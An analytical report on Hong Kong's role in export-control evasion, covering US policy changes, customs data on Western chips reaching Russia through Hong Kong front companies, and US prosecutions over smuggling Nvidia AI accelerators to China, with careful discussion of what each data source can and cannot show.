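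Some sellers may also have been slow to adjust. Hong Kong still has its own entry in export declarations, so a sales clerk could still think of it as separate from China. Bickett's complaint that suppliers still treat the city as a reliable trading partner fits this explanation. But this mistake matters less for ordinary chips, because a clerk who correctly applied the rules for China would also conclude that a civilian sale needed no licence.

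### Too late, too political, or too great a burden?

Ford thought the change was overdue. He says the earlier policy pretended that Hong Kong was not part of China, and he blames it on the optimistic assumption of the 1990s that trade and engagement would make China more liberal. He was especially concerned about "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces, which Beijing made a national strategy in 2014. Ford says he began calling for changes to export controls on China in July 2018, soon after he joined the State Department.

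The record supports him on timing. BIS had found illegal re-exports through Hong Kong by 2014, and its regulations allowed it to suspend a licence exception without notice, so it could have closed licence exceptions GBS and APR to the city without an executive order. Instead, it added one licence requirement to the country chart and then asked for more documents.

There was a reasonable case for that milder approach. Both the 2014 and the 2017 measures relied on Hong Kong's government to enforce its own licensing law, and the United States still regarded that government as a partner. If the partnership worked, American officials would learn more from shared records than from treating the city as hostile. Ford's paper does not show how much technology reached the mainland through the exceptions, which is hard to establish because exporters could use them without asking permission first.

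The law itself partly explains the charge that the change was political. The Hong Kong Policy Act allowed the president to withdraw separate treatment if the city lost its autonomy, so the decision had to be about Hong Kong's relationship with Beijing. The protests of 2019 and the security law led to the decision, and Ford himself treats the repression of the protests as a reason to stop selling American equipment to the Hong Kong police. In 2014 BIS had cited its analysis of trade information, but in the two rules of 2020 it cited no new evidence of diversion and inferred a greater risk from the loss of autonomy.

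That inference makes sense for goods bound for the mainland. If Beijing can direct Hong Kong's officials, it can tell them not to inspect cross-border goods too closely. The inference is less convincing for Iran, whose suppliers were using private companies in the city years before the security law gave Beijing more control. That control might still make them less likely to be prosecuted.

The third complaint is that the change burdened lawful trade. BCLP's *BIS Rule Changes The Gift That Keeps on Giving*, a law firm's note, stresses how little time exporters had in December. A shipment that newly needed a licence could go ahead under the old terms only if it was already at the dock or on its way when the rule took effect on 23 December, and it had to arrive by 22 January. The rule also extended to Hong Kong a requirement to file an electronic declaration for nearly every item on the control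 list, whatever its value.

BIS estimated that the December rule would add four hours a year to the time all exporters together spent on licence applications, at a cost of $120. At its figure of 42.5 minutes per application, that is fewer than six applications a year. The July suspension probably added more work, but BIS said only that the increase in licences would fit within its existing estimate of 31,878 hours a year for all destinations.

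These are forecasts made before the rules took effect, and they include only the time needed to fill in a form. They leave out the weeks an exporter may wait for an answer, the sales it loses to Japanese or European competitors in the meantime, and the orders it never takes because a licence seems unlikely. Actual numbers of Hong Kong applications, approvals and refusals for 2019 and 2021 would measure the burden much better and help show how much trade had depended on the old exceptions. If BIS was even roughly right, the December rule changed the licensing position of very few shipments, which is consistent with how little it disturbed companies buying ordinary chips.

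## What customs records show about chips sent to Russia

Russian customs records are the closest thing to a count of the chips that reached Russia through Hong Kong companies after the invasion of Ukraine. The records usually name the sender, the buyer and the brand. But the Russian government has hidden more and more of its trade since 2022, so the count has become less reliable.

### Where the records come from

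When Example Trading's 10,000 microcontrollers arrive in Moscow, the importer files a customs declaration. It lists the importer, the consignor (the sender, here Example Trading), and a description of the goods with their brand, weight and value. It also includes their code in the Harmonized System, the international classification of traded goods. Codes beginning 8542.3 cover most chips, and the common high priority items are a list of 50 Harmonized System codes. The importer has little reason to hide an American brand, because buying an American chip doesn't break Russian law. The declared value should be the $150,000 that the importer paid, not the $60,000 that reached Texas.

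Russia has restricted access to all its foreign trade statistics since April 2022, officially to protect Russian companies from sanctions (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Researchers have since worked from individual customs declarations that data companies and non-profits collect. The company that supplied the New York Times asked not to be named because it feared losing its access. Nobody outside Russia can be sure how complete these collections are.

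### How many chips reached Russia

The largest count is worldwide and comes from *The Illicit Flow of Technology to Russia Goes Through This Hong Kong Address* (Krolik and Mozur, 2024), a New York Times investigation. It examined nearly 800,000 shipments of chips under customs code 8542.3 between 1 July 2021 and 4 January 2024, and found that more than 6,000 companies had sent Russia nearly $4 billion worth since the invasion. The intermediaries were in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey, India, Serbia and Singapore. The reporters compared the data with versions from other data suppliers and interviewed companies that appeared in it.

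In the last three months of 2023, Russia imported almost as many of these chips as in the same months of 2021, but paid far more for them. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, put Russia's imports of the same kinds of chips at close to $300 million in December 2023, compared with $50 million to $150 million a month in early 2020 and 2021, although the total weight had fallen slightly. They conclude that export controls made chips more expensive for Russia. That is probably right, since every intermediary adds a markup, but a switch to more advanced chips would also raise the value per kilogram.

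But according to exporting countries' own statistics, which the United Nations collects, Russia's imports of such chips in 2022 and 2023 were only a third to a half of their level before the invasion. One possible reason for the gap is that when a trader gives a false destination as goods leave Hong Kong, the goods are missing from Hong Kong's recorded exports to Russia but appear in Russia's import records. Goods that a Hong Kong company sells from a warehouse in another country are also missing from the city's figures.

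Even the Russian records can understate Hong Kong's role. Kossek and Stewart noticed that in some versions of the data, imports from Hong Kong fell sharply from March 2023 and were replaced by imports from Malaysia, Taiwan, Vietnam, Thailand and the United States. But the suppliers' locations showed that almost all of these goods still came from Hong Kong companies. All five places make or package chips, so the data may have begun to list the country of manufacture. Anyone who counted only by the listed country would have concluded that Hong Kong had nearly left the trade.

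Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2024) puts Hong Kong's share of Russia's 2023 imports at 30.9 per cent for military goods and 18.1 per cent for critical components, compared with 38 and 38.9 per cent for mainland China. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that researches security threats, counted about $528 million of microelectronics passing through Hong Kong to Russian companies in the first half of 2023, and found that the city overtook the mainland in June. Hong Kong was therefore usually the second-largest source and sometimes the largest.

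### 135 Bonham Strand

Krolik and Mozur traced part of the trade to Room 704 at 135 Bonham Strand, an office building near Hong Kong's financial district. When the Times visited in June 2024, nobody answered, and an air-conditioning advertisement was stuck in the door. Two Russian businessmen, Alexey Chichenev and Mikhail Vinogradov, had controlled at least 11 companies at the building by 2022.

Only two of the 11, Kvantek and Superchip, sold chips to Russia before the invasion. In the second half of 2021 Kvantek shipped $4.1 million worth, and Superchip shipped much less. In the second half of 2022 each shipped about $4 million worth, and a third company, Saril Overseas, shipped $7 million. Saril's first recorded shipment to Russia was a $95,000 batch of AMD chips in July 2022, but Chichenev had controlled the company since 2008. The pair had used their companies for property development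 and other trade, so they could enter the chip business without forming a new company.

The Bonham Strand companies sold a little over $21 million worth of chips to Staut, a Russian military electronics supplier and the largest customer in the Times's account. That is about half of 1 per cent of the $4 billion total for all 6,000 companies. Some retellings greatly exaggerate the importance of this address. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia* attributes the whole sum to "one Hong Kong address".

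The Staut sales also show why investigators need more than customs data. After the US Treasury imposed restrictions on Staut in July 2023, several Bonham Strand companies moved their shipments to two other Russian buyers, Chipdevice and Leningrad Microwaves. The customs records showed only a change of customer. The reporters used Russian company records and website registrations to find that both buyers shared owners with Staut.

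Chichenev told the Times that he did not know who was behind the companies and had forgotten how they came to be in his name. He said he had been helping "a friend of my friend in Moscow" and "just made payments to the U.S. or Taiwan", and that the companies were closing. The Treasury had sanctioned him the month before the article appeared.

### What Hong Kong companies sent in late 2023

Using records from C4ADS, Bickett found that Hong Kong senders shipped $1.973 billion worth of goods of all kinds to Russia in the last five months of 2023. Eleven of the 25 most valuable categories were on the common high priority list, and these made up 74,318 shipments worth $750 million. The true figure for priority goods should be somewhat higher, because he left out categories below the top 25.

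The dates are in some doubt. Bickett's text gives the period as August to December, but the heading of the table behind the figure reads April to December. If the heading were correct, the monthly average would be about $83 million instead of $150 million.

Chips made up less than half of the $750 million in goods. Bickett describes the four largest categories as semiconductors, but two of them are complete machines. One, the largest category at $214 million, is equipment for sending and receiving data, such as network switches and routers. The other is computer processing units. Across all the categories, four are integrated circuits, and they total $354 million. That is still a large sum, and Russia's armed forces need network equipment too.

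Bickett then looked more closely at December 2023. He selected cargoes in the same 11 categories whose declared manufacturer was American, European or from an allied Asian country. These 6,489 cargoes came from 206 Hong Kong companies and were worth $63.7 million, an average of slightly less than $10,000 per cargo. Texas Instruments or Analog Devices was the declared manufacturer of 43 per cent of them.

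The companies behind these averages were very different. Chipgoo Electronics sent 348 cargoes, the second-highest number, worth only $94,000 in total, or about $270 each. All of them went to Altrabeta, a sanctioned company in St Petersburg. DEXP International sent just 17 cargoes, all to one computer wholesaler in Vladivostok, but they were worth $4.71 million, more than any other company's. An investigator who ranks senders by number of cargoes will therefore start with parts sellers like Chipgoo rather than DEXP, which ranks first by value.

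Chipgoo advertises Western chips on its own website and makes little effort to hide. It may have lied to its suppliers about where the chips were going, or they may never have asked. Customs records don't show which, because they begin with the shipment to Russia.

### Piraclinos

Piraclinos Limited, the company that advertised charcoal and fertiliser, is the most convincing example of a front company in Bickett's sample. In December 2023 it shipped more than $2.5 million of priority goods to VMK, a sanctioned supplier of electronics to a Russian maker of electronic warfare systems. Piraclinos shipped such goods to nobody else that month, and VMK received none from any other Hong Kong company. The great majority of Piraclinos's shipments to Russia recorded in 2022 and 2023 were chips, and none was charcoal or fertiliser.

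Other evidence suggests the same. Parts of Piraclinos's website were nonsense text. One of its former directors was a director of 176 Hong Kong companies, and a former owner had been a director or secretary of 121 companies in Cyprus. Both appear to have worked for firms that supply directors and secretaries to other companies, so they may have known little about Piraclinos. Bickett suspects that Piraclinos was a front for VMK itself, but he could not find out who ran it.

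One entry accounts for about four-fifths of the value that Piraclinos shipped in December. It lists a $2.03 million cargo of amplifier chips made by Compound Photonics, an Arizona company that made tiny displays and no amplifiers. Either the manufacturer or the contents must be wrong, and Bickett cannot tell whether somebody made a mistake or was hiding something. Piraclinos's other shipments to VMK follow the same pattern, so the case for calling it a front holds without this cargo. Including the cargo would, however, greatly affect any estimate of how many American chips Piraclinos supplied.

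### Two later counts

StateWatch used Russian customs records from January 2024 to February 2025, provided by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. It found 55 Hong Kong companies that had together supplied Russia with at least $55 million worth of Western goods on the priority list. Twenty-one of them (38 per cent) were founded after the invasion, and 17 (30.9 per cent) were already under sanctions.

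Russian citizens founded eight of the 55 companies, and people from Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Estonia and India founded another five. StateWatch takes this as a sign of direct Russian involvement, which is a reasonable inference for the eight with Russian founders. But a founder can be a nominee, as the people behind Piraclinos probably were, so the other 47 companies may also have had Russian owners.

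One company, BK SMKs New Material Technology, supplied more than $20 million of the $55 million. It sold networking equipment from Mellanox, an Nvidia brand, through a logistics company in the United Arab Emirates. Data-transmission equipment made in Taiwan and the Czech Republic accounts for about $32 million of the total. StateWatch lists the three leading categories for each of the five main countries of origin, and the chips on that list are worth only about $1.7 million.

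*Bypassing the Blockade*, the most recent of the four studies, came out in February 2026. Bickett co-wrote it for the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, which also published his 2024 report. The new study covers priority goods from 28 manufacturers, of which 23 have their headquarters in Europe and five are Polish subsidiaries of global companies. According to StateWatch's *At Least $200M Worth of Microchips, Military and Dual-Use Equipment Reached Russia*, the researchers combined Hong Kong and Russian customs data with company registers and reports on parts Ukrainian soldiers recovered from Russian weapons. They documented more than $200 million worth of goods reaching Russia through Hong Kong.

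The Swiss chipmaker STMicroelectronics accounts for $80.2 million of this, in more than 7,600 shipments between March 2022 and February 2024. The Dutch companies NXP and Nexperia account for another $26.2 million and $12.4 million. "European" here refers to the brand. STMicroelectronics made the vast majority of the goods in Malaysia, China and Morocco, so most of them probably never passed through European customs.

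The busiest sender was Woeroon Electronic Sourcing, together with its sister company in Shenzhen. *How Hong Kong Exports European Technology to Russia*, a summary by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO, reports that Woeroon made nearly 26,000 shipments worth about $28 million between 2022 and 2024, and that more than half were microchips. The average shipment was worth little more than $1,000. Woeroon was among the top five suppliers for 18 of the 28 manufacturers, yet no Western government had sanctioned it. It did not answer questions from ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists.

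| Study | Goods | Period | Senders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krolik and Mozur | Chips of all brands | Invasion to 4 January 2024 | More than 6,000 companies worldwide | Nearly $4 billion |
| Bickett | Eleven categories of priority goods | August to December 2023 | Hong Kong companies | $750 million |
| StateWatch | Western priority goods | January 2024 to February 2025 | 55 Hong Kong companies | At least $55 million |
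| *Bypassing the Blockade* | Priority goods from 28 mostly European manufacturers | 2022 to 2024 | Traders using Hong Kong | More than $200 million |

Only the Times study comes from a news organisation. Two of the others come from a foundation that campaigns against the Hong Kong government. StateWatch prepared its report with Hong Kong Watch and a Hong Kong diaspora group, and the report cites Bickett's earlier work, so its similar conclusion about the city's role is not fully independent of his. These groups all want tougher sanctions.

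ICIJ quotes the foundation as calling Hong Kong the "single largest global transshipment node" for Western technology bound for Russia, Iran and North Korea. For Russia, the 2023 figures support a more modest claim, because mainland China supplied more than Hong Kong that year. The foundation's language calls for more caution than its arithmetic, since the underlying records came from other organisations.

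### Why the totals cannot be added or read as a trend

Adding the four totals would count many of the same chips more than once. Suppose a Hong Kong trader sent a box of STMicroelectronics processors to Moscow in December 2023. If the records are complete, the box counts toward the Times's $4 billion, Bickett's $750 million and the $200 million in *Bypassing the Blockade*.

Reading the totals as a trend would be just as misleading. Bickett's sample for December 2023 and StateWatch's count look the most comparable, because both cover Western priority goods from Hong Kong companies. Bickett's figure is $63.7 million for one month, while StateWatch's averages about $4 million a month. Read as a trend, this would mean that sanctions had stopped almost 94 per cent of the trade.

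But Bickett chose goods by the manufacturer's nationality, whereas StateWatch appears to have chosen them by where they were made. A Texas Instruments chip from a Malaysian factory would count as American in Bickett's sample but might not appear in StateWatch's. StateWatch also seems to have included only companies that shipped more than $100,000 worth of goods. Chipgoo, which shipped $94,000 worth in December 2023, would have fallen below that threshold if it had shipped nothing else. StateWatch notes that less Russian trade data has been available since 2024, so some of the fall may be due to missing records.

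### Whether the trade has slowed

A US Commerce Department official told Reuters in 2024 that priority goods passing through Hong Kong had fallen 28 per cent between January and May. The official expressed confidence in the source, which covered imports into Russia. The comparison was probably fair, meaning that it used the same goods and the same source throughout, but five months is a short period in a trade where a single cargo can be worth millions.

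Later figures for the whole of 2024 support the claim. The Insider's *Tightening loopholes*, an analysis of customs data by a Russian investigative outlet, found that Russia's imports of industrial goods fell 30 per cent, from $11 billion in 2023 to $7.7 billion in 2024. Imports of some types of electronics fell tenfold. These figures cover imports from all countries, and they may share the weakness of the official's figures, because both rely on what Russian customs officers recorded. But Hong Kong's largest banks were refusing Russian payments that year, which is independent evidence that the trade had become harder. A real decline in 2024 seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

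By 2025 the customs records had become too incomplete to show which chips were reaching Russia. The Insider found that shipments of many critical goods had disappeared from the customs database although the importers were still in business, and concluded that Russian officials had stopped entering them to protect suppliers from sanctions. The gaps cover 180 categories of goods, mostly electronics and industrial equipment, according to an extract from its findings on the blog benborges.xyz (2025). A count of the remaining entries would therefore show a collapse in imports even if the goods were still arriving.

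Parts from the battlefield show that the trade has continued. Swissinfo's *Switzerland leads Europe in technology found in Russia's weapons* reports that a satellite-positioning module from a Russian drone was made in March 2025. Brussels Signal's *Russian drones packed with European tech* (2026) describes a press investigation that identified parts from 19 European manufacturers, some of them produced in 2025. Intermediaries in Hong Kong and mainland China had shipped thousands of units, worth tens of millions of euros. But wreckage cannot show the volume of trade, because investigators see only the parts that survive in the weapons they recover.

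### What a record proves about a company

A customs record is good evidence of what goods a Russian importer declared and which company it named as the sender. That can be enough to expose a cover story like Example Trading's.

The consignor is not always the seller. Corp-Link International Logistics, a Hong Kong freight company in business since at least 2009, was the consignor of 118 cargoes in Bickett's December sample. It also appeared in a "care of" line on 658 cargoes from 21 other companies. Some of these companies may have been independent customers, and others little more than names that Corp-Link handled. About three-quarters of Corp-Link's 2023 trade with Russia was in priority goods, compared with 46 per cent for all Hong Kong cargoes. Bickett suggests that it had come to specialise in such shipments.

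Customs records also don't show who owns the companies. In 2024 Bickett could not determine where Chipgoo had come from. *Bypassing the Blockade* places it in the same corporate network as Woeroon, a group of legally separate companies that share addresses and directors. The researchers could make that connection only by combining customs data with company registers.

The records also don't prove that a chip is genuine. The importer declares the brand, and counterfeits are sold on the open market where brokers trade surplus chips. In late 2022 a Hong Kong company called Agu Information Technology sent a Russian wholesaler more than 60,000 chips, worth $18.7 million, which were listed in the records as Intel products. Agu claimed on its website that it bought directly from manufacturers, but Intel said it had no record of dealing with Agu. The chips could have been genuine ones from a broker,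 or counterfeits. A marked chip from a recovered missile is better evidence of the brand, but it seldom shows which shipment the chip came in.

Manufacturers have trouble tracing even genuine goods back from a Russian declaration. Swissinfo describes a case in which antenna connectors from the Swiss company Huber+Suhner reached a Hong Kong supplier of the Russian military in January 2024. The documents did not show how the connectors got there or who handled them on the way. Huber+Suhner investigated but could not reconstruct the transaction because too much information was missing.

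It is hardest to establish whether a company's directors knew what it was shipping. Pixel Devices, a Hong Kong company, shipped at least $210 million of electronics to Russia between April and October 2022. Its only director at the time, a Spaniard living in Catalonia, told Reuters that he was new and "not sure what goods are moving". The Times found a similar case in Canada. Alburton Enterprises, a British Virgin Islands company, had sent Russia more than $9 million of restricted technology, and its only publicly listed director was a retired man in a Toronto suburb. He said he had agreed a decade earlier to receive the company's official post for a small fee and had not heard from it for nine years. Either man may have been lying, but the customs records are consistent with both accounts.

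A criminal case can reveal more than customs records, because investigators can obtain messages, bank records and testimony. Maxim Marchenko, a Russian living in Hong Kong, used three companies there to buy tiny American-made displays, suitable for rifle scopes, and send them to Russia. As his orders grew, the manufacturer, eMagin, asked him who would use the displays, did not believe his answers and alerted the authorities. Marchenko pleaded guilty to smuggling and money laundering in February 2024, and a US court sentenced him to three years in prison that July.

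## Hong Kong's part in the smuggling of AI accelerators

Criminal cases are also the best evidence on AI accelerators, which smugglers often describe falsely to customs. The United States brought at least six prosecutions over Nvidia accelerators in 2025 and 2026. Prosecutors say that Hong Kong companies helped pay for the chips in two of the cases, and that in one of these a Hong Kong company was also the hidden buyer. They have not described any Hong Kong company presenting itself to an American seller as the customer.

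Exports of accelerators to Hong Kong have required a US licence since 2022, so a buyer there cannot openly give its own address when ordering them, although Example Trading Limited does so for ordinary chips. The declared buyer is usually in Southeast Asia or the United States.

### Six prosecutions

The values below include failed attempts. "None reported" does not necessarily mean "none", because prosecutors describe the conduct they have charged rather than every place the goods or money passed through.

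| Case | Alleged value | Front or intermediary | Hong Kong's part | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Not stated | California exporter; recipients in Singapore and Malaysia | Payer, possibly also recipient | Two people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | Texas | Hidden buyer, payer and transit point | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
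| Janford Realtor | About $3.9 million | Florida | None reported | Four people charged |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million for the first order | Thailand | Home of one defendant | Three people charged |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | Southeast Asia | None reported | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao charged |
| EarthMade Computer | More than $300 million | California exporter; goods through Malaysia and Singapore | None reported | Lui charged |

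The Super Micro case accounts for about 80 per cent of the stated value.

### The hidden buyer in Operation Gatekeeper

Hong Kong's role is clearest in Operation Gatekeeper, the investigation described in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. On 10 October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

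The Wire China, a news magazine, traced two of the orders through court documents. In October 2024 Hao Global paid the computer maker Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight accelerators. Hsu told Lenovo that they were for a customer in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the baseboards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong, which seems to have been only a transit point for that order.

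The real buyer in the second order was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, which carried 2,400 accelerators and cost $55.6 million. He told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents stopped the first part of the order in Atlanta in February 2025.

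Lenovo dealt with a Texas buyer that named a Thai end user, while the Hong Kong company stayed hidden behind both. Lenovo has called the transaction "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who lied, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. An American front has an advantage over a Hong Kong one because a sale from North Carolina to Texas is not an export and so needs no licence.

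Fortune Global may itself have been a front. It was incorporated in 2020, and its sole registered owner is a person named Wang Lei. But The Wire China found that somebody had set up its website with an email address from Shengda Global Service Technology, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and that a supplier had called Fortune Global a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. This is good evidence of a close relationship, but it does not prove that Shengda controlled Fortune Global. If it did, an investigator who traced the $1.5 million would have reached a Hong Kong company whose ownership records did not show any link to Shengda.

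Prosecutors allege that people at the Hong Kong company did more than send money. After the seizure in Atlanta, the smugglers sent accelerators to warehouses around New York. Workers there allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN", and others exported the goods to Canada as "adapters". In May 2025 BIS agents quietly removed a stock of accelerators from a New Jersey warehouse, and the smugglers apparently believed that thieves had taken it. A person affiliated with Fortune Global offered an undercover agent $1 million for the return of the stock.

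The Hong Kong company wanted to check the goods before paying. According to the Department of Justice, Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, helped recruit the inspectors and agreed to tell them not to mention China. An affiliate then wired the $1 million to an account that the US government controlled. Agents seized the goods when trucks came for them the next day. Yuan pleaded not guilty, as did Fanyue Gong, the New York businessman accused of running the relabelling.

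The accelerators that reached China may have been worth much less than $160 million. Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000, but a study by the research group Epoch AI, discussed below, cites his plea deal and counts 1,776 that reached China, about a quarter of the order.

### Payments from Hong Kong for goods sent elsewhere

In the ALX Solutions case, one group of companies paid for the goods and another received them. Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* describes the charges against Geng and Yang, who ran ALX from El Monte, California. Prosecutors allege that the pair exported restricted technology without licences between October 2022 and July 2025, and link ALX to at least 21 shipments to companies in Singapore and Malaysia, including a falsely labelled consignment of H100s in December 2024.

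Al Jazeera reports that the companies in Singapore and Malaysia that received ALX's shipments did not pay for them. Firms in Hong Kong and mainland China paid ALX instead, including a China-based company that sent $1 million in January 2024. A bank or supplier that saw both the shipping and payment records would have had good reason to question the mismatch. An export declaration names the recipient but not the payer, so an investigator with only the customs papers would have been led to Singapore or Malaysia.

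The Hong Kong firms may also have received some of the goods. BBC's *Trio charged over alleged plot to smuggle Nvidia chips*, which is mainly about the Super Micro case, has one sentence on what appears to be this prosecution. It says that the defendants diverted goods from Malaysia and Singapore to companies based in Hong Kong, among other places. Because this is weak evidence, the table lists this role only as possible.

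Hong Kong is a convenient place to pay from because it has no exchange controls, but smugglers can find payers elsewhere. Hao Global also received money through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan.

### Fronts in Florida, Thailand and Malaysia

Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, the alleged front in Tampa, had never completed a property deal. In the alleged scheme described in OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*, Bitworks, a hardware distributor in Alabama, bought accelerators through official channels and sold them to Janford. Gerut reports that 400 A100s went from Janford to China between October 2024 and January 2025. US agents stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

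The only connection with Hong Kong in that account is that Hon Ning Ho, the US citizen who controlled Janford, was born there, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. His birthplace is not evidence that chips or money passed through the city.

Stanley Yi Zheng has a closer connection to Hong Kong, where he lived when US agents arrested him in March 2026. He is one of three men who allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English placed the order in the name of a Thai company, certified that the servers were not going to China, and paid more than $20 million towards it. Before a compliance review in January 2024, English asked the seller to add Zheng and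 Matthew Kelly to the emails.

The order already had a signed certificate and a large payment behind it, but the seller became suspicious when it noticed that Zheng's company was based in China. It also thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai end user and could not, and the sale collapsed. A second attempted purchase, of 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, also failed. Zheng seems to have understood that a visible link to China could endanger a sale. When Kelly drafted a message that March to recruit partners, Zheng told him to take out every reference to China.

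Greg Lui owned EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold technology worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Chinese government. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) adds that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in ten months of 2024. In one alleged deal, Lui shipped 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later admitted to an official in Malaysia that they had gone on to a buyer in China.

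The two shipping companies played the same role in Malaysia that Hong Kong firms allegedly played for ALX. Using a Malaysian company also has the advantage that the payment comes from the same country as the delivery address.

### The Super Micro servers

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, and others sold $2.5 billion worth of them to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent many on to China. Kovar reports that the servers travelled through Taiwan and were repackaged before the last leg. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an August 2025 count of 2,107 servers in which the buyer and its helpers allegedly showed inspectors non-working dummies.

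Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to his role in the scheme, and his plea became public in October 2026. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* describes him as an outside consultant to Super Micro. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Steven Chang, formerly of Super Micro's Taiwan office, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case, according to MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

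On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, to the case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. BIS had put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on the Entity List two weeks before prosecutors added Shao. Shao heads a Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026).

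Hong Kong has no role in any of these accounts. But prosecutors also allege that most of the servers reached China through a network of outside brokers, and the accounts do not give the locations of those brokers' companies. If a single Hong Kong broker had handled a tenth of the goods, it would have moved $250 million worth, more than the total for Gatekeeper.

### How much of the trade touches Hong Kong

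Counting cases exaggerates Hong Kong's importance, because the two that involve Hong Kong companies, Hao Global and ALX, are small. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures the computing power of the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged by the end of 2025, converting each into an equivalent number of H100s. The total is about 282,000. Super Micro accounts for roughly 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, while Hao Global and ALX together account for fewer than 3,400, or 1.2 per cent.

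Epoch AI treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases. The December indictment suggests they may overlap. If they do, the list counts some servers twice. Even if every Megaspeed chip were counted twice, the share of the two Hong Kong cases would rise only to about 2 per cent.

This figure could still be much too low for the trade as a whole. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so more than half may never have become public. The cases that reach American courts are also a skewed sample, because US agents can arrest a reseller in California much more easily than a broker in Kowloon. A Hong Kong company that bought accelerators from a dealer in Malaysia, with no American involved, might never appear in an indictment.

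On present evidence, Hong Kong is not the favoured place to register front companies that buy AI accelerators, although it is for those that buy ordinary chips for Russia. Accelerator smugglers choose fronts that sellers can ship to without a licence, and sellers need one to ship to a Hong Kong company. Once the seller is satisfied, a Hong Kong company can still pay for the goods, own them or receive them, and trade records from other Asian countries show more of this later stage.

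### *Covert Compute*

In *Covert Compute* (September 2026), C4ADS searched Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records for restricted Nvidia chips, counting only chips that a document explicitly mentioned. It found 50 export shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

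C4ADS's summary gives one total for both destinations, so it supports the claim that some shipments ended in Hong Kong but can't be used to estimate how many. A delivery in Hong Kong also wouldn't prove that the chips stayed there.

The average shipment was worth $268,000, close to the price of one of the servers that Lui allegedly sent to Kuala Lumpur. The 50 shipments together were worth about a twelfth of the value in Operation Gatekeeper. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, which must be right, because its method depends on exporters naming the chip. It would not have counted the accelerators that left New York as "adapters". The method is therefore more likely to detect small traders who were careless, or who saw no need to hide a shipment between two Asian countries, than large networks that lied about the contents.

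The study's other cases involve routes to China in which Hong Kong has no stated role. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, often as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also examined the owners of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and found that some of them may have ties to mainland China.

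### A Hong Kong company named as the recipient

Hong Kong companies usually stay off the paperwork, with at least one exception. AEOW/INPACT (2025), a group that publishes open-source investigations, found trade records from July and October 2024 showing that a Vietnamese company, Etron Vietnam Technologies, sent A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong. One consignment contained eight and the other sixteen, together enough to fill three servers.

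Elb's ownership was public. A press article identified the company, incorporated in 2019, as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, an electronics manufacturer listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. Suzhou Etron set it up to buy electronics and expand abroad. The Vietnamese sender appears to belong to the same group. AEOW/INPACT regards the shipments as a way round US export controls. The shipments would have needed a US licence, but trade data do not record whether anybody had one, so the data alone cannot show that either company broke the law.

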